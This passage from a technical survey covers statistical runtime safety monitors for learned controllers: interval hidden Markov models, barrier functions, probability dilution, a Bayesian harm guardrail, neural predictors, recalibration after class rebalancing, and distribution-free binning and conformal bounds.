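This can make a monitor overconfident even if its estimator has no calibration error. Suppose a car is near the edge of the track half the time and far from it the other half, and the next command is always the same. The estimator identifies the position in half of all windows, and in the rest it gives "near" and "far" a probability of 0.5 each. A car far from the edge always stays safe, while one near it stays safe 90% of the time if the estimator has identified its position, but only 50% of the time if it hasn't, because the controller then steers badly over the following steps.

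Near cars are safe 70% of the time overall, so 0.70 is the correct table entry. When the estimator is unsure, the monitor reports 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85, but the true probability of safety in these windows is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The monitor therefore overstates safety when the controller also has poor information. A sufficiently pessimistic table entry for near cars, such as 0.50, would prevent this.

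An observation by Cleaveland and colleagues suggests that the effect may be real. The monitor that used the filter's distribution distinguished safe from unsafe windows about as well as the monitor that used the true levels, which surprised them. They hypothesize that the distribution contains information about how well the estimator will perform in the near future. If so, the report contains information about safety that the true state does not, and the theorem's independence assumption is false in the paper's experiment.

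### Models with a range of probabilities

The table comes from a single model, and its error probabilities may be wrong. Skurka and colleagues instead learn a range of models and base each report on the worst one. They start from the hidden Markov model, which has a finite set of states, a probability for each transition between states, and a probability for each observation in each state. An interval hidden Markov model replaces each transition probability with a lower and an upper bound.

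Suppose an aircraft is about to land while a vehicle crosses the runway. The learned model gives a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 that the vehicle will clear the runway in time, and the sensors do not yet show whether it will. The risk of a collision is then between 0.1 and 0.3, and the monitor reports 0.3. In general, the monitor reports the highest risk that any model with probabilities within the learned intervals gives for the observations so far. If the true model is one of these, the reported risk is at least as high as the true risk.

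The time needed to compare the infinitely many models grows only polynomially with the number of observations. The algorithm makes a copy of the model for each step of the observation sequence and treats the choice of probabilities within the intervals as a series of actions. A standard model checker can then find the actions with the highest risk. For a benchmark with 2,161 states, 12 observations and a horizon of 20 steps, producing a report took 20 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for an ordinary hidden Markov model.

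The monitor learns its intervals by counting transitions. Each interval starts out almost as wide as possible, for example from 0.01 to 0.99, and has a weight that limits how quickly new data can change it. Suppose that the weight is 10 and that 30 of 100 visits to a state lead to a particular next state. The new bounds are

(10 × 0.01 + 30) / 110 = 0.27 and (10 × 0.99 + 30) / 110 = 0.36.

If the observed frequencies fall outside the old intervals, the method uses a smaller weight, so the new data count for more. Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the data grow without limit, if the learner knows the correct set of states.

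This does not ensure that the intervals contain the true probabilities after a finite amount of data, as caution requires. After 10,000 visits with 3,000 transitions, the interval in the example would run from 0.2997 to 0.3007. Sampling error alone typically makes an observed frequency of 0.30 differ from the true probability by about 0.005, so the interval would probably miss the true probability. The interval's width shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of visits, while the sampling error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. With enough data, the monitor is therefore close to ideal but no longer reliably cautious.

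The experiments suggest that this was rarely a problem at the sample sizes used. The benchmarks were a game of snakes and ladders, two robots that must not collide, and an aircraft landing on a runway with ground traffic. On the smaller benchmarks, the interval monitor missed fewer failures than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, with one exception, and its false alarm rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's. On a robot benchmark, the interval monitor overstated the risk for almost every observation sequence, while an ordinary hidden Markov model understated it for almost half of them.

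The difference was largest in a model that Skurka and colleagues designed with regions the system almost never enters. The ordinary model had only a few samples from these regions and sometimes assigned a low risk to very dangerous sequences. The interval model still had wide intervals there, so it reported a high risk.

The exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which the researchers hid some of the state variables from the learner. The true model was then outside the learned range, and the monitor sometimes understated the risk. All the methods failed on the two largest airport benchmarks, which had 10,760 and 21,520 states. One version did not finish within 12 hours, and the monitors that did finish gave risks far from the ideal ones. These models are small by the standards of robotics, since even ten state variables with ten values each have ten billion combinations.

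The interval monitor performed better than two methods that learned directly from data, without a model: a simple regression, and a neural network combined with conformal prediction. The interval monitor had an advantage, because its learner knew the states and possible transitions in advance. Skurka and colleagues also point out that the conformal method was designed for systems without randomness in their dynamics.

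### Barrier functions that use observations

A barrier function bounds the probability of failure without dividing the state space into boxes. It assigns every state a nonnegative number v, which is at least 1 in every unsafe state and whose expected value does not rise from one step to the next while the system is safe. Suppose that v is 0.1 in the current state. Since v reaches at least 1 in every future that fails and is never negative in the others, its average would have to rise above 0.1 if more than 10% of futures failed. The probability of ever failing is therefore at most 0.1, with no limit on the time horizon.

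An ordinary barrier function gives a bound for a starting state and ignores what happens later. *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions* updates the bound with observations, each of which places the system in a certain region at a certain time. The probability of failure given these observations is

P(failure and these observations) / P(these observations).

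The method computes an upper bound p for the numerator and a lower bound q for the denominator, so the safety probability is at least 1 − p/q. For example, if p is 0.02 and q is 0.50, the bound is 0.96. If the assumptions are correct, this bound holds for every observation sequence, so the monitor does not overestimate the safety probability.

The bound can be very loose when the observations are unlikely. If p is still 0.02 but q is only 0.05, the bound drops to 0.60, and if q is below 0.02, the bound is negative and useless. Unlikely observations usually lower p as well, but any slack in p has a greater effect when q is small. Taking p as the maximum over all possible starting states and q as the minimum adds more slack, because the system started in only one state.

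The paper tested the method on nine systems with one to three state variables. Five observations raised the bound from 0.436 to 0.873 for one oscillating system and lowered it from 0.704 to 0.124 for another system. The paper interprets these changes as adaptation to the system's actual behavior, but a bound of 0.124 could mean either that the system is in danger or that the bound is loose. The results don't include failure counts, which would distinguish between these explanations.

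Updates took at most 0.05 seconds with two observations and between 0.2 and 5.6 seconds with five. The five-observation updates took longer than the initial calculation in two systems, and would be too slow for a car that records 20 images a second. The method also requires known equations of motion and a known distribution of disturbances, and the system must be in the observed region. An engineer would have to derive this region from the camera image and would need a guarantee that it is correct.

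### Probability dilution

A model can be completely correct and still give a low risk because the sensor is bad. Suppose that a sensor places an obstacle 2 metres to the side of a vehicle's path, and that the two collide if the true offset is less than 1 metre. If the sensor error has a normal distribution, a common calculation treats the true offset as normally distributed around 2 metres, with the standard deviation of the sensor. The probability of a collision is then the share of this distribution between −1 and 1 metre:

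| Standard deviation of the sensor | Calculated collision probability |
|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.24 |
| 20 m | 0.04 |
| 100 m | 0.008 |

A worse sensor makes the vehicle seem safer because it spreads the probability over hundreds of metres, so very little of it falls within the two metres where a collision occurs. Satellite operators call this effect probability dilution. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) explains that the calculation would be right if the obstacle itself moved randomly over 100 metres, because it would then rarely hit anything. Here the spread comes from sensor noise, which does not affect where the obstacle is.

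If the uncertainty in the distance between two satellites is ten times their combined radius, the calculated probability that they will avoid a collision is at least 99.5%, even if they are heading straight for each other. A NASA team treated encounters as high risk when the calculated collision probability exceeded 0.00044. Balch and colleagues calculate that, at this level of uncertainty, about 91% of impending collisions would be classed as high risk. The share falls to 65% when the uncertainty is 20 times the combined radius, and to zero above about 34 times. For objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, 34 times is 170 metres, and uncertainties of hundreds of metres are common.

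Their false confidence theorem generalizes the problem. If a method expresses uncertainty about a fixed quantity as an ordinary continuous probability distribution, there is always some false statement to which it will almost certainly assign a high probability. The proof takes a region around the true value so small that the distribution puts almost no probability there. The false statement that the true value lies outside that region therefore gets almost all of the probability. "The obstacle is not within 1 metre of the path" is a statement of this kind when the sensor is poor.

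The theorem guarantees only that such statements exist, and many of them are of no practical interest. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, also concedes that false confidence is no concern if a genuine prior (the distribution of the unknown quantity before the measurement) is available. The calculation in the table uses a flat prior, which treats all offsets as equally likely. If obstacles really are spread evenly over a wide area, a reading of 2 metres from the 100-metre sensor is followed by a collision in only 0.8% of cases, so the reported probability is calibrated.

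However, the reply depends on the prior being right. Suppose instead that 10% of obstacles are within 1 metre of the path, because other vehicles tend to use the same lane, and that the rest are spread evenly over 500 metres on either side. The same reading from the 100-metre sensor then gives a collision probability of about 0.31, nearly 40 times as high. The 2-metre sensor gives about 0.95. As the sensor gets worse, the probability approaches the initial 10% instead of zero. The dilution toward zero therefore comes from the flat prior, and a monitor that used that prior in traffic would be dangerously overconfident.

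Even with the right prior, a calibrated monitor can miss most collisions. Among 10,000 readings for which a collision probability of 0.008 is correct, there will be 80 collisions. The monitor will miss all of them, because the safety probability of 0.992 is above the earlier threshold of 0.98. At a loss of 49 per failure and 1 per false alarm, the total loss is 3,920, compared with 9,920 for using the fallback every time. The low detection rate that Balch and colleagues criticize is then a limitation of the sensor, and preventing more collisions at a lower total loss requires better information.

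### The worst plausible theory

A monitor can also guard against a wrong model by using several models, weighted by how well they fit the data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes this as a guardrail that would block an AI system's dangerous actions. Each model, called a theory, predicts a probability of harm for the action under consideration. Bayes' rule gives each theory a posterior, its probability after the observations so far.

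An average over the theories, weighted by their posteriors, can understate the risk if the true theory predicts harm but has a small weight. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee in which the one member who is right loses the vote. Their method instead selects the theory with the highest value of

posterior × predicted probability of harm

and reports the harm that this theory predicts. A theory can therefore raise the alarm only if it predicts a high risk and is also reasonably plausible.

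Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the reported risk is at least the true risk. The selected theory has the highest product of posterior and predicted probability of harm, so its product is at least as large as that of the true theory. Since the selected theory's posterior is no higher than the true theory's, it must predict at least as much harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory eventually reaches the highest posterior if the observations are independent draws from one source, the set of theories is countable, and the true theory has a prior above zero.

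The theorem does not give the number of observations this takes. Before that number is reached, the selected theory may predict less harm than the true one. Successive camera images are also far from independent, and this result does not carry over to dependent data, so the paper treats such data separately.

For a real vehicle, the hardest requirement to meet is probably that the set contains the true theory. If that theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the theories that come closest to predicting the observations overall. Such a theory might predict ordinary driving very well and still be wrong about skidding on ice, which contributes little to the fit because it is rare. The interval monitor has the same weakness when the true model lies outside its intervals. It also treats all models within the intervals alike, while Bengio and colleagues give implausible ones less weight.

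The price of this caution is an increase in false alarms. Bengio and colleagues note that there is generally a trade-off between the tightness of such a bound and the probability that it holds. Suppose that three theories have these posteriors and predictions:

| Posterior | Predicted risk | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.0050 |

The products sum to an average risk of 0.0077, or a safety probability of 0.992. With a threshold of 0.98, the controller would stay in charge. The cautious rule uses the theory in the last row, which is 99% likely to be wrong, and gives a safety probability of 0.50, so the fallback takes over.

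If the theory in the top row is true, 999 of every 1,000 such interventions are false alarms, with a total loss of 999. Leaving the controller in charge would lead to one failure, with a loss of 49. If the theory in the last row is true, the interventions prevent 500 failures and reduce the loss by 24,000, net of false alarms. Weighted by the posteriors, the expected loss per 1,000 windows is about 992 with intervention and about 377 without it. The cautious rule is therefore justified only if the engineers have reason to think that 0.01 is too low.

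## Learning the probability from images and past runs

The methods so far all need a model of the system's states. For a car that steers by camera, engineers would also need a model of how each state produces an image, including shadows, glare and motion blur, and they rarely have one. They can instead record many runs, note when the car leaves the track, and train a neural network to predict from the images when it will do so.

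### Imitating a model checker

Early work kept the model and used a neural network only to speed up the calculation. In *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches*, Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2021) extend a method they introduced in 2019. For most of their test systems, they sampled 20,000 states, used a model checker or a simulator to check whether the system could reach an unsafe state within the horizon, and trained a small network on the results. For a system with three water tanks, the model checker took about four minutes to check 100 states, while the network took about two milliseconds per state, over 1,000 times faster.

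Across six simulated systems, the networks labelled 99.68% of the test states correctly on average. A second classifier caught nearly all of the errors, but it had to reject 4% to 6% of all predictions to do so. These networks output a yes or no, and they require the full state as input.

Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, extend the method to noisy, incomplete observations. One version predicts the answer directly from the observations, and the other estimates the states first. For systems with random dynamics, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, simulate many futures from each state and train the network on the distribution of results. All these versions need a model to produce the labels, so the network also learns the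 model's mistakes.

### The direct predictor

Mao and colleagues do not use the model. Each of their training examples is a short sequence of images and commands, labeled with whether the system was safe k steps later. They tested the simulated racing car, the simulated cart-pole, and the donkey car, a small physical car that has to stay in the right-hand lane of a track. For the racing car, they collected 240,000 training examples and another 180,000 for calibration, validation and testing.

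The simpler of the two designs is a direct predictor, which the paper calls monolithic. A single network receives the recent images and returns a score for "safe". Training adjusts the network to give high scores to image sequences with safe outcomes and low scores to the others.

Each training example for this network is labeled only with whether the outcome was safe. From many such labels, the network has to learn both how the car moves and what counts as leaving the track, and it learns them for a single horizon. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2024), an earlier version of the work, names the fixed horizon as the main drawback of the direct design, because changing it means retraining the whole network.

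### The composite predictor

The composite predictor has three parts. An encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers called a latent state. A forecaster predicts future latent states from past ones. An evaluator then classifies the forecast as safe or unsafe. The encoder and forecaster together form a world model, a learned model that forecasts future observations from past observations and actions.

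Only the evaluator needs safety labels. The encoder comes from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into 32 numbers and reconstruct the image from them. The forecaster learns from recorded runs, using the later images as the correct answers for its predictions. Mao and colleagues argue that each part has an easier task than the single network in the direct design, and they report better results at long horizons.

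The encoder may discard details that matter for safety. An autoencoder can keep the average pixel error low by reproducing the grass and the sky, even if it shifts the edge of the track by a few pixels. The 2024 version therefore added a penalty for reconstructed images that an evaluator misclassified.

Mao and colleagues train the forecaster to minimize squared error, which is lowest in expectation when the forecast is the average of the possible futures. This average can look safe even if the individual futures are not, as with the water-tank monitor that looked up only the mean level. The evaluator receives only one forecast, so its score does not reflect how widely the futures differ.

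The evaluator learned from real images but has to classify forecast images that are blurred or distorted. For the racing car, it missed 0.4% of the unsafe cases among ordinary images but 53% among heavily distorted forecasts. Forecast images also have no labels, because no real car was in the situations they show. In 2024, Mao and colleagues tried training an evaluator on images with altered brightness, inverted colours and added blur. They also wrote a rule by hand that cropped the image around the car and used the average pixel value to decide whether the car was on the track. Such a rule works only for this camera and this track.

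A forecast can also look realistic and be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Some methods train several forecasters and treat disagreement between them as a warning, but here the disagreement stayed low even though the forecasts were wrong. However, the gap between each forecast and the latent state inferred from the next image grew when the car entered the zone.

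The composite design's forecasts can be checked sooner than a direct predictor's. In a car that records 20 images a second, for example, the forecast for the next step can be compared with the next image a twentieth of a second later. A direct prediction with a five-second horizon cannot be checked until the five seconds are over.

### What the camera does not record

Neither design can recover information that is missing from the images. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, which it had to lift before the wax exceeded 72°C. In 20 trials, a safety system that used an ordinary camera and an infrared camera always lifted the pan in time. The version with only the ordinary camera failed in 85% of trials. A classifier that used the ordinary camera's images was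 still 87% accurate at identifying overheating, mainly because the wax was at a safe temperature in most images. Its accuracy was 63% when safe and unsafe images counted equally.

In a second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only world model gave a spill probability below 0.2. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, this happened for only one movement.

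This result probably exaggerates the overconfidence of the camera-only model. All 50 trials used a full bottle, but half of the training runs had used an empty one. A monitor that can't distinguish full bottles from empty ones should report about half the risk that applies to a full bottle, so even an ideal one would underestimate the risk in this test. A reported risk below 0.2 is still too low for a movement that would almost certainly spill rice from a full bottle.

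Mao and colleagues restrict their method to systems whose safety can be inferred from sensor data. They exclude, for example, an aircraft whose structural safety depends on stresses inside its components, which no camera image would show.

### Why the raw score is not a probability

The last layer of either design produces two numbers, a for "safe" and b for "unsafe". A formula called softmax converts them into a score:

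s = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

The scores for "safe" and "unsafe" lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as probabilities do, but that doesn't ensure that 90% of the windows with a "safe" score of 0.9 are safe.

One reason is overconfidence. Training minimizes the log loss, and a network that already labels every training window correctly can reduce this loss further by moving its scores closer to 0 and 1. It then gives similarly extreme scores to new windows, including those it gets wrong. Mao and colleagues report that their uncalibrated predictors commonly gave scores that were too high above 0.5 and too low below it.

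The other reason is that engineers often change the mix of training data on purpose. When failures are rare, a network can reach high accuracy by labeling every window safe. Mao and colleagues therefore resample the training data until half of the windows are safe and half are unsafe. The network then learns probabilities that fit the resampled data, in which failures are more common than in real operation.

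### Undoing the rebalancing

Suppose 950 of 1,000 windows are safe and 50 are unsafe, and a certain kind of image appears in 10% of each group. It then appears in 95 safe windows and five unsafe ones, so the correct probability of safety is 0.95. After rebalancing, it appears in equal numbers of safe and unsafe windows, so the ideal score is 0.5.

For the general case, let r be the natural safe rate, and let f and g be the probabilities of the observed images in a safe window and an unsafe one. Bayes' rule gives the correct probability p for the natural mix and the ideal score s for the balanced mix:

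p = rf / (rf + (1 − r)g) and s = f / (f + g).

The second equation means that f and g are in the ratio s to 1 − s. Substituting this into the first gives

p = rs / (rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)).

With r = 0.95, the correct probability of safety is 0.95 for a score of 0.5 and 0.994 for a score of 0.9. The correct odds (the ratio of safe to unsafe windows) are the score's odds multiplied by r/(1 − r), which is 19 in this example.

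With the earlier threshold of 0.98, the fallback should take over when the raw score drops below 0.72. If engineers skip this correction and apply 0.98 to the raw score, the fallback takes over whenever the risk of failure exceeds about 1 in 930, although it is justified only above 1 in 50.

In this example, the raw score understates safety, which leads to false alarms. The error reverses if most windows are unsafe. Mao and colleagues noted in 2024 that the share of safe windows fell as they lengthened the horizon. With a natural safe rate of 0.30, a score of 0.5 means a safety probability of only 0.30, so the uncorrected score is dangerously high.

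Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, discuss an equivalent formula for data from which engineers have removed part of the larger class. They point out that it is exact only if the network's scores are ideal for the balanced data. If the ideal score is 0.7 but an overconfident network returns 0.9, the formula gives a failure risk of 0.6% instead of the true 2.2%.

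The formula also assumes that rebalancing changes only how often each kind of window appears. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that the formula did not work for a method that creates synthetic examples of the rare class, because these differ from real ones. Mao and colleagues suggest that future work could use a generative model to produce more unsafe examples, which would probably cause the same problem.

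The benefits of rebalancing are also doubtful. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022) found that rebalancing did not improve the AUC of logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and made it strongly overestimate the probability of the rare outcome. According to the review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), changing the decision threshold catches as many rare cases without distorting the probabilities. These findings come mostly from medical and other tabular data, so image networks may behave differently. But a monitor whose threshold is set from the costs does not need a score centred on 0.5.

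### Recalibrating on held-out data

Engineers can correct both problems at once by recalibrating the scores against outcomes in windows that the network did not train on. These windows must have the natural mix of safe and unsafe outcomes, because recalibrating on rebalanced windows produces probabilities for the balanced mix. In 2024, Mao and colleagues rebalanced both their training and test data, so good calibration on that test would not carry over to ordinary driving.

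**Temperature scaling** works with the log-odds of the score, z = log(s / (1 − s)), and divides them by a number T, the temperature. The recalibrated probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T)).

Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out windows. With T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence, but it can't undo rebalancing, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is.

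**Logistic scaling**, also known as Platt scaling, fits a slope c and a shift d:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(cz + d))).

With c = 1 and d = log 19 ≈ 2.94, this is the rebalancing correction for r = 0.95. A slope c below 1 also reduces overconfidence. The traditional version uses the score s instead of z. Phelps and colleagues prove that this version can't correct a network that is perfect on the rebalanced data, because the rebalancing correction is a straight line in z but not in s.

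**Histogram binning** sorts the held-out windows into bins by score and replaces each score with the fraction of windows in its bin that were safe. It assumes nothing about the shape of the error, but a bin with few windows can have an unusually high or low fraction by chance, so a higher score may get a lower probability.

**Isotonic regression** prevents such reversals. It finds the probabilities with the lowest squared error that never fall as the score rises. Suppose that the held-out windows have only five different scores:

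| Raw score | Windows | Safe windows | Safe fraction | Isotonic probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 22 | 0.88 | 0.872 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.872 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.872 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 196 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The safe fraction falls from 0.90 to 0.85 between scores 0.5 and 0.7, so the method merges these two groups. The merged group has 87 safe windows out of 100, or 0.87. This is below the 0.88 of the group before it, so the method merges that group as well, which gives 109 out of 125, or 0.872. The safe fraction now never falls as the score rises, so the merging stops.

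Isotonic regression can overstate safety at the highest scores. If the 300 highest-scoring windows all turn out safe, it assigns them a probability of exactly 1. But if the windows are independent, 300 safe windows are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure risk of up to about 1%. Under the earlier threshold of 0.995, a 1% risk should trigger the fallback, but an estimate of 1 leaves the controller running.

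Mao and colleagues compared these four methods and three others, and selected the one with the lowest ECE for each system. Isotonic regression worked best for the racing car, and an ensemble of near-isotonic regressions (ENIR) worked best for the cart-pole and the donkey car. ENIR averages several fits that penalize reversals without forbidding them.

Flexible methods did well in the two simulated systems, as expected with calibration sets of 60,000 and 90,000 windows. The selection may also have favoured them, because the paper describes a single calibration set for both fitting the methods and choosing between them, and isotonic regression by construction matches the safe fractions in the data it is fitted to. The ECE also doesn't penalize a method for merging windows with different risks.

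At a horizon of 60 steps, recalibration reduced the ECE of one direct predictor for the racing car from 0.072 to 0.008, but it reduced the ECE of one direct predictor for the donkey car only from 0.210 to 0.197.

Some of the published figures can't be right, however. The Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE, because the average of squared errors is at least the square of the average error. For one cart-pole predictor before recalibration, the paper gives an ECE of 0.739 and a Brier score of 0.190, but an ECE that high requires a Brier score of at least 0.546. Several other pairs of values conflict in the same way, including some from after recalibration, so the size of the improvement from recalibration is uncertain.

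Experiments in other fields also show that rebalancing classes can harm calibration. Liu tested classifiers built from decision trees on five public datasets. Balancing the classes by discarding examples raised the average ECE from 0.052 to 0.186. Balancing them with synthetic examples gave an ECE of 0.061, which logistic scaling on held-out data reduced to 0.021. However, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* cites simulations in which recalibration could not always remove the damage from rebalancing.

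### The cost of labelled failures

All of this requires recorded failures, which are easy to collect in a simulator because the car can leave the track thousands of times and its true position is always available. Mao and colleagues chose simulated systems partly because real driving datasets rarely contain safety violations.

Labelling over 10,000 images for the donkey car took people about 5 to 10 hours, or two to four seconds per image. That is a manageable amount of work, but the donkey car fails often and harmlessly, since crossing a lane line counts as a failure. If only one window in 1,000 were unsafe, 10,000 labelled windows would contain about ten unsafe ones, which might all overlap and come from a single incident.

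An extra sensor can reduce the labelling work. Kim and colleagues used the infrared camera to label overheated wax automatically, and a monitor trained on these labels could run with the ordinary camera alone. Labelling only the most informative cases can also reduce the work. Bortolussi and colleagues had the model checker label additional states for which the network's prediction was unreliable. This improved the network with fewer labels than random sampling needed. With a physical car, engineers can choose which recordings to label, but they can't easily create a dangerous state to see what happens.

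Engineers can also provoke failures, for example by driving too fast into bends. The share of failures in such data doesn't show how often failures occur in ordinary driving, so engineers need a separate estimate of the natural safe rate r to convert scores into probabilities. If they assume 0.99 when the true rate is 0.95, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.99 instead of 0.95, and the monitor understates the risk fivefold. Even with the right rate, the correction works only if the provoked failures look like natural ones.

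## What binning and conformal prediction can guarantee

Recalibration makes a monitor's reports match the outcomes in held-out windows, but it does not show how far off the reports could be in new ones. Ideally, each report would come with an interval that contains the true probability of safety for the current images with, say, 95% confidence. The interval would have to be valid for any controller, camera and track, because engineers don't know how the images and failures of a learned controller are distributed. Such a distribution-free guarantee assumes only that the recorded windows and the new one are independent draws from the same source.

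### The limit for a single input

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves that intervals guaranteed to contain the true probability at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution, can't be precise if inputs never repeat. Camera image sequences practically never do. If no single input has a positive probability of occurring, the intervals must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time.

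This makes the intervals very wide. If the true probability is 0.5 for every window, an interval from 0.49 to 0.51 would be ideal, but it contains neither 0 nor 1. To contain the outcome 95% of the time, the interval has to run from 0 to 1 in at least 90% of windows. The requirement is already weak, because it allows intervals that miss the true probability for some inputs, as long as they contain it for 95% of inputs on average.

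The proof compares two worlds that produce the same data. In the first, every image sequence has a 50% chance of a safe outcome, decided by a new coin toss each time the sequence occurs. The second world uses a list of a billion image sequences from the first, but a single coin toss permanently fixes the outcome of each one, so its true probability of a safe outcome is exactly 0 or 1. Engineers who draw 1,000 sequences from this list have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing the same one twice, and without a repeat they can't tell which world they are in.

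A distribution-free method must also work in the second world, where the true probability of each sequence equals its outcome, so its intervals there must contain the outcome 95% of the time. The data look the same in the first world, so the method produces the same intervals, and these must contain the outcome about as often. A longer list removes the small remaining difference. Collecting more data doesn't help, since the list can always be much longer than the data set.

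Barber also derives the smallest possible average width. If every window has the same probability of safety, the limits at 95% confidence are:

| True probability of safety | Smallest average width |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 |

An interval 0.30 wide can't show whether the probability is above a threshold of 0.98. It has to be that wide because the data can show that 3% of windows fail, but not how the risk is spread. Every window might have a risk of 3%, or 3% of windows might be certain to fail. With an average risk of 0.03, at most 5% of windows can have a risk of 0.60 or more, because 5% of 0.60 is already 0.03. A risk interval from 0 to 0.60 is therefore correct for at least 95% of windows. Barber's method halves the average width to 0.30 by drawing the upper end at random between 0 and 0.60, so an interval's width is unrelated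 to the danger in that window.

A neural network's reported probability may still be close to the true probability for each window. The theorem only rules out proving this from recorded outcomes without further assumptions. Engineers could assume, for example, that similar images have similar risks, which would allow narrower intervals. But this assumption might fail where it matters most, since a shift of a few pixels can separate a car on the track from one leaving it.

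### Guarantees for bins

Guarantees are easier to give for groups of windows than for single ones. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, show that a distribution-free guarantee is possible if the monitor reports only a limited number of values. Histogram binning meets this condition because the monitor reports only the safe fractions of its bins. Thousands of held-out windows can fall into the same bin, so engineers can estimate its true safe fraction like any other proportion.

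Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, limits the error of this estimate. If a bin holds n independent windows, the probability that the observed fraction is off by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / (2n)).

For 1,000 windows, ε is about 0.043. If 950 of them are safe, the bin's true safe fraction is between 0.907 and 0.993 with 95% confidence. Ten bins of 1,000 windows each are all within their bounds with at least 95% confidence if each bin has at most a 0.5% chance of error, which raises ε to about 0.055. A monitor that subtracts 0.055 from every observed fraction therefore gives conservative estimates in all ten bins with at least 95% confidence.

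Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which half of the windows are safe, so its error bound is looser than necessary for bins where the safe fraction is near 1. Gupta and colleagues use a bound that narrows when nearly all outcomes in a bin are the same. With ten bins of 1,000 windows each, it limits the error to about 0.030 for a bin with 990 safe windows, but to only 0.076 for one with 500. Under the earlier threshold of 0.98, an observed safe fraction of 0.99 justifies leaving the controller in charge only if the error is at most 0.01. Guaranteeing that takes about 4,300 windows in the bin with this bound and about 30,000 with Hoeffding's.

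The guarantee holds only if engineers fix the bins before counting outcomes. Gupta and colleagues use part of the held-out data to place the boundaries so that each bin has about the same number of windows, and the rest to count outcomes. Engineers must also decide in advance how many windows to collect, because the bound is invalid if they stop as soon as it looks good enough. Gupta and colleagues derive another bound that remains valid whenever engineers stop. They describe the resulting increase in the bound as small, but for the bin with 990 safe windows, the bound roughly doubles to 0.06.

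The windows must also be independent. If 1,000 overlapping windows come from 50 runs, and all the windows from a run have the same outcome, the bin has only 50 independent observations. Hoeffding's bound for a single bin is then 0.19 instead of 0.043.

Binning also can't show how much the risk varies within a bin. Monitor A from the earlier example always reports 0.95, so it has a single bin. After 1,000 windows, that report would have a bound of 0.043, even though the bin mixes easy windows with hard ones.

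Temperature scaling and logistic scaling have no comparable guarantee. Both convert different raw scores into different probabilities, so if the raw scores practically never repeat, neither do the recalibrated ones. Barber's argument then applies to scores instead of images. Gupta and colleagues' proof implies that an error bound that holds for every distribution at 95% confidence cannot fall below 0.225, however much data is used.

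This result covers the worst case, in which the safe fraction can jump up and down between neighbouring scores. The proof does not rule out isotonic regression, which merges scores into steps. A logistic curve may fit a real network very well, but the guarantee then depends on assuming that it does. Engineers can also combine the methods by fitting the curve, then binning its output and counting outcomes on separate data.

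### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out data to set a bound that a new error exceeds with at most a chosen probability. It bounds the outcome of a window, whereas binning estimates a probability. It is therefore of little use for the labels "safe" and "unsafe". If 95% of windows are safe, always predicting "safe" meets a 95% guarantee, just as it achieves 95% accuracy.

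It is more useful for predicting a margin, such as the smallest distance between the car and the edge of the track over the next five seconds. The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Engineers train a predictor of the margin on some runs and set aside others for calibration, in this example nine.
2. For one window from each calibration run, they subtract the actual margin from the predicted one. Sorted, the nine differences are −12, −7, −3, 0, 2, 5, 8, 14 and 30 centimetres. Positive values mean that the predictor was too optimistic.
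3. They choose a confidence level, multiply it by the number of calibration runs plus one, and round up. For 80%, this gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth difference is 14.
4. The monitor subtracts 14 from every new prediction. A predicted margin of 40 centimetres becomes a lower bound of 26. A predicted margin of 10 becomes −4, so the monitor can't declare the window safe.

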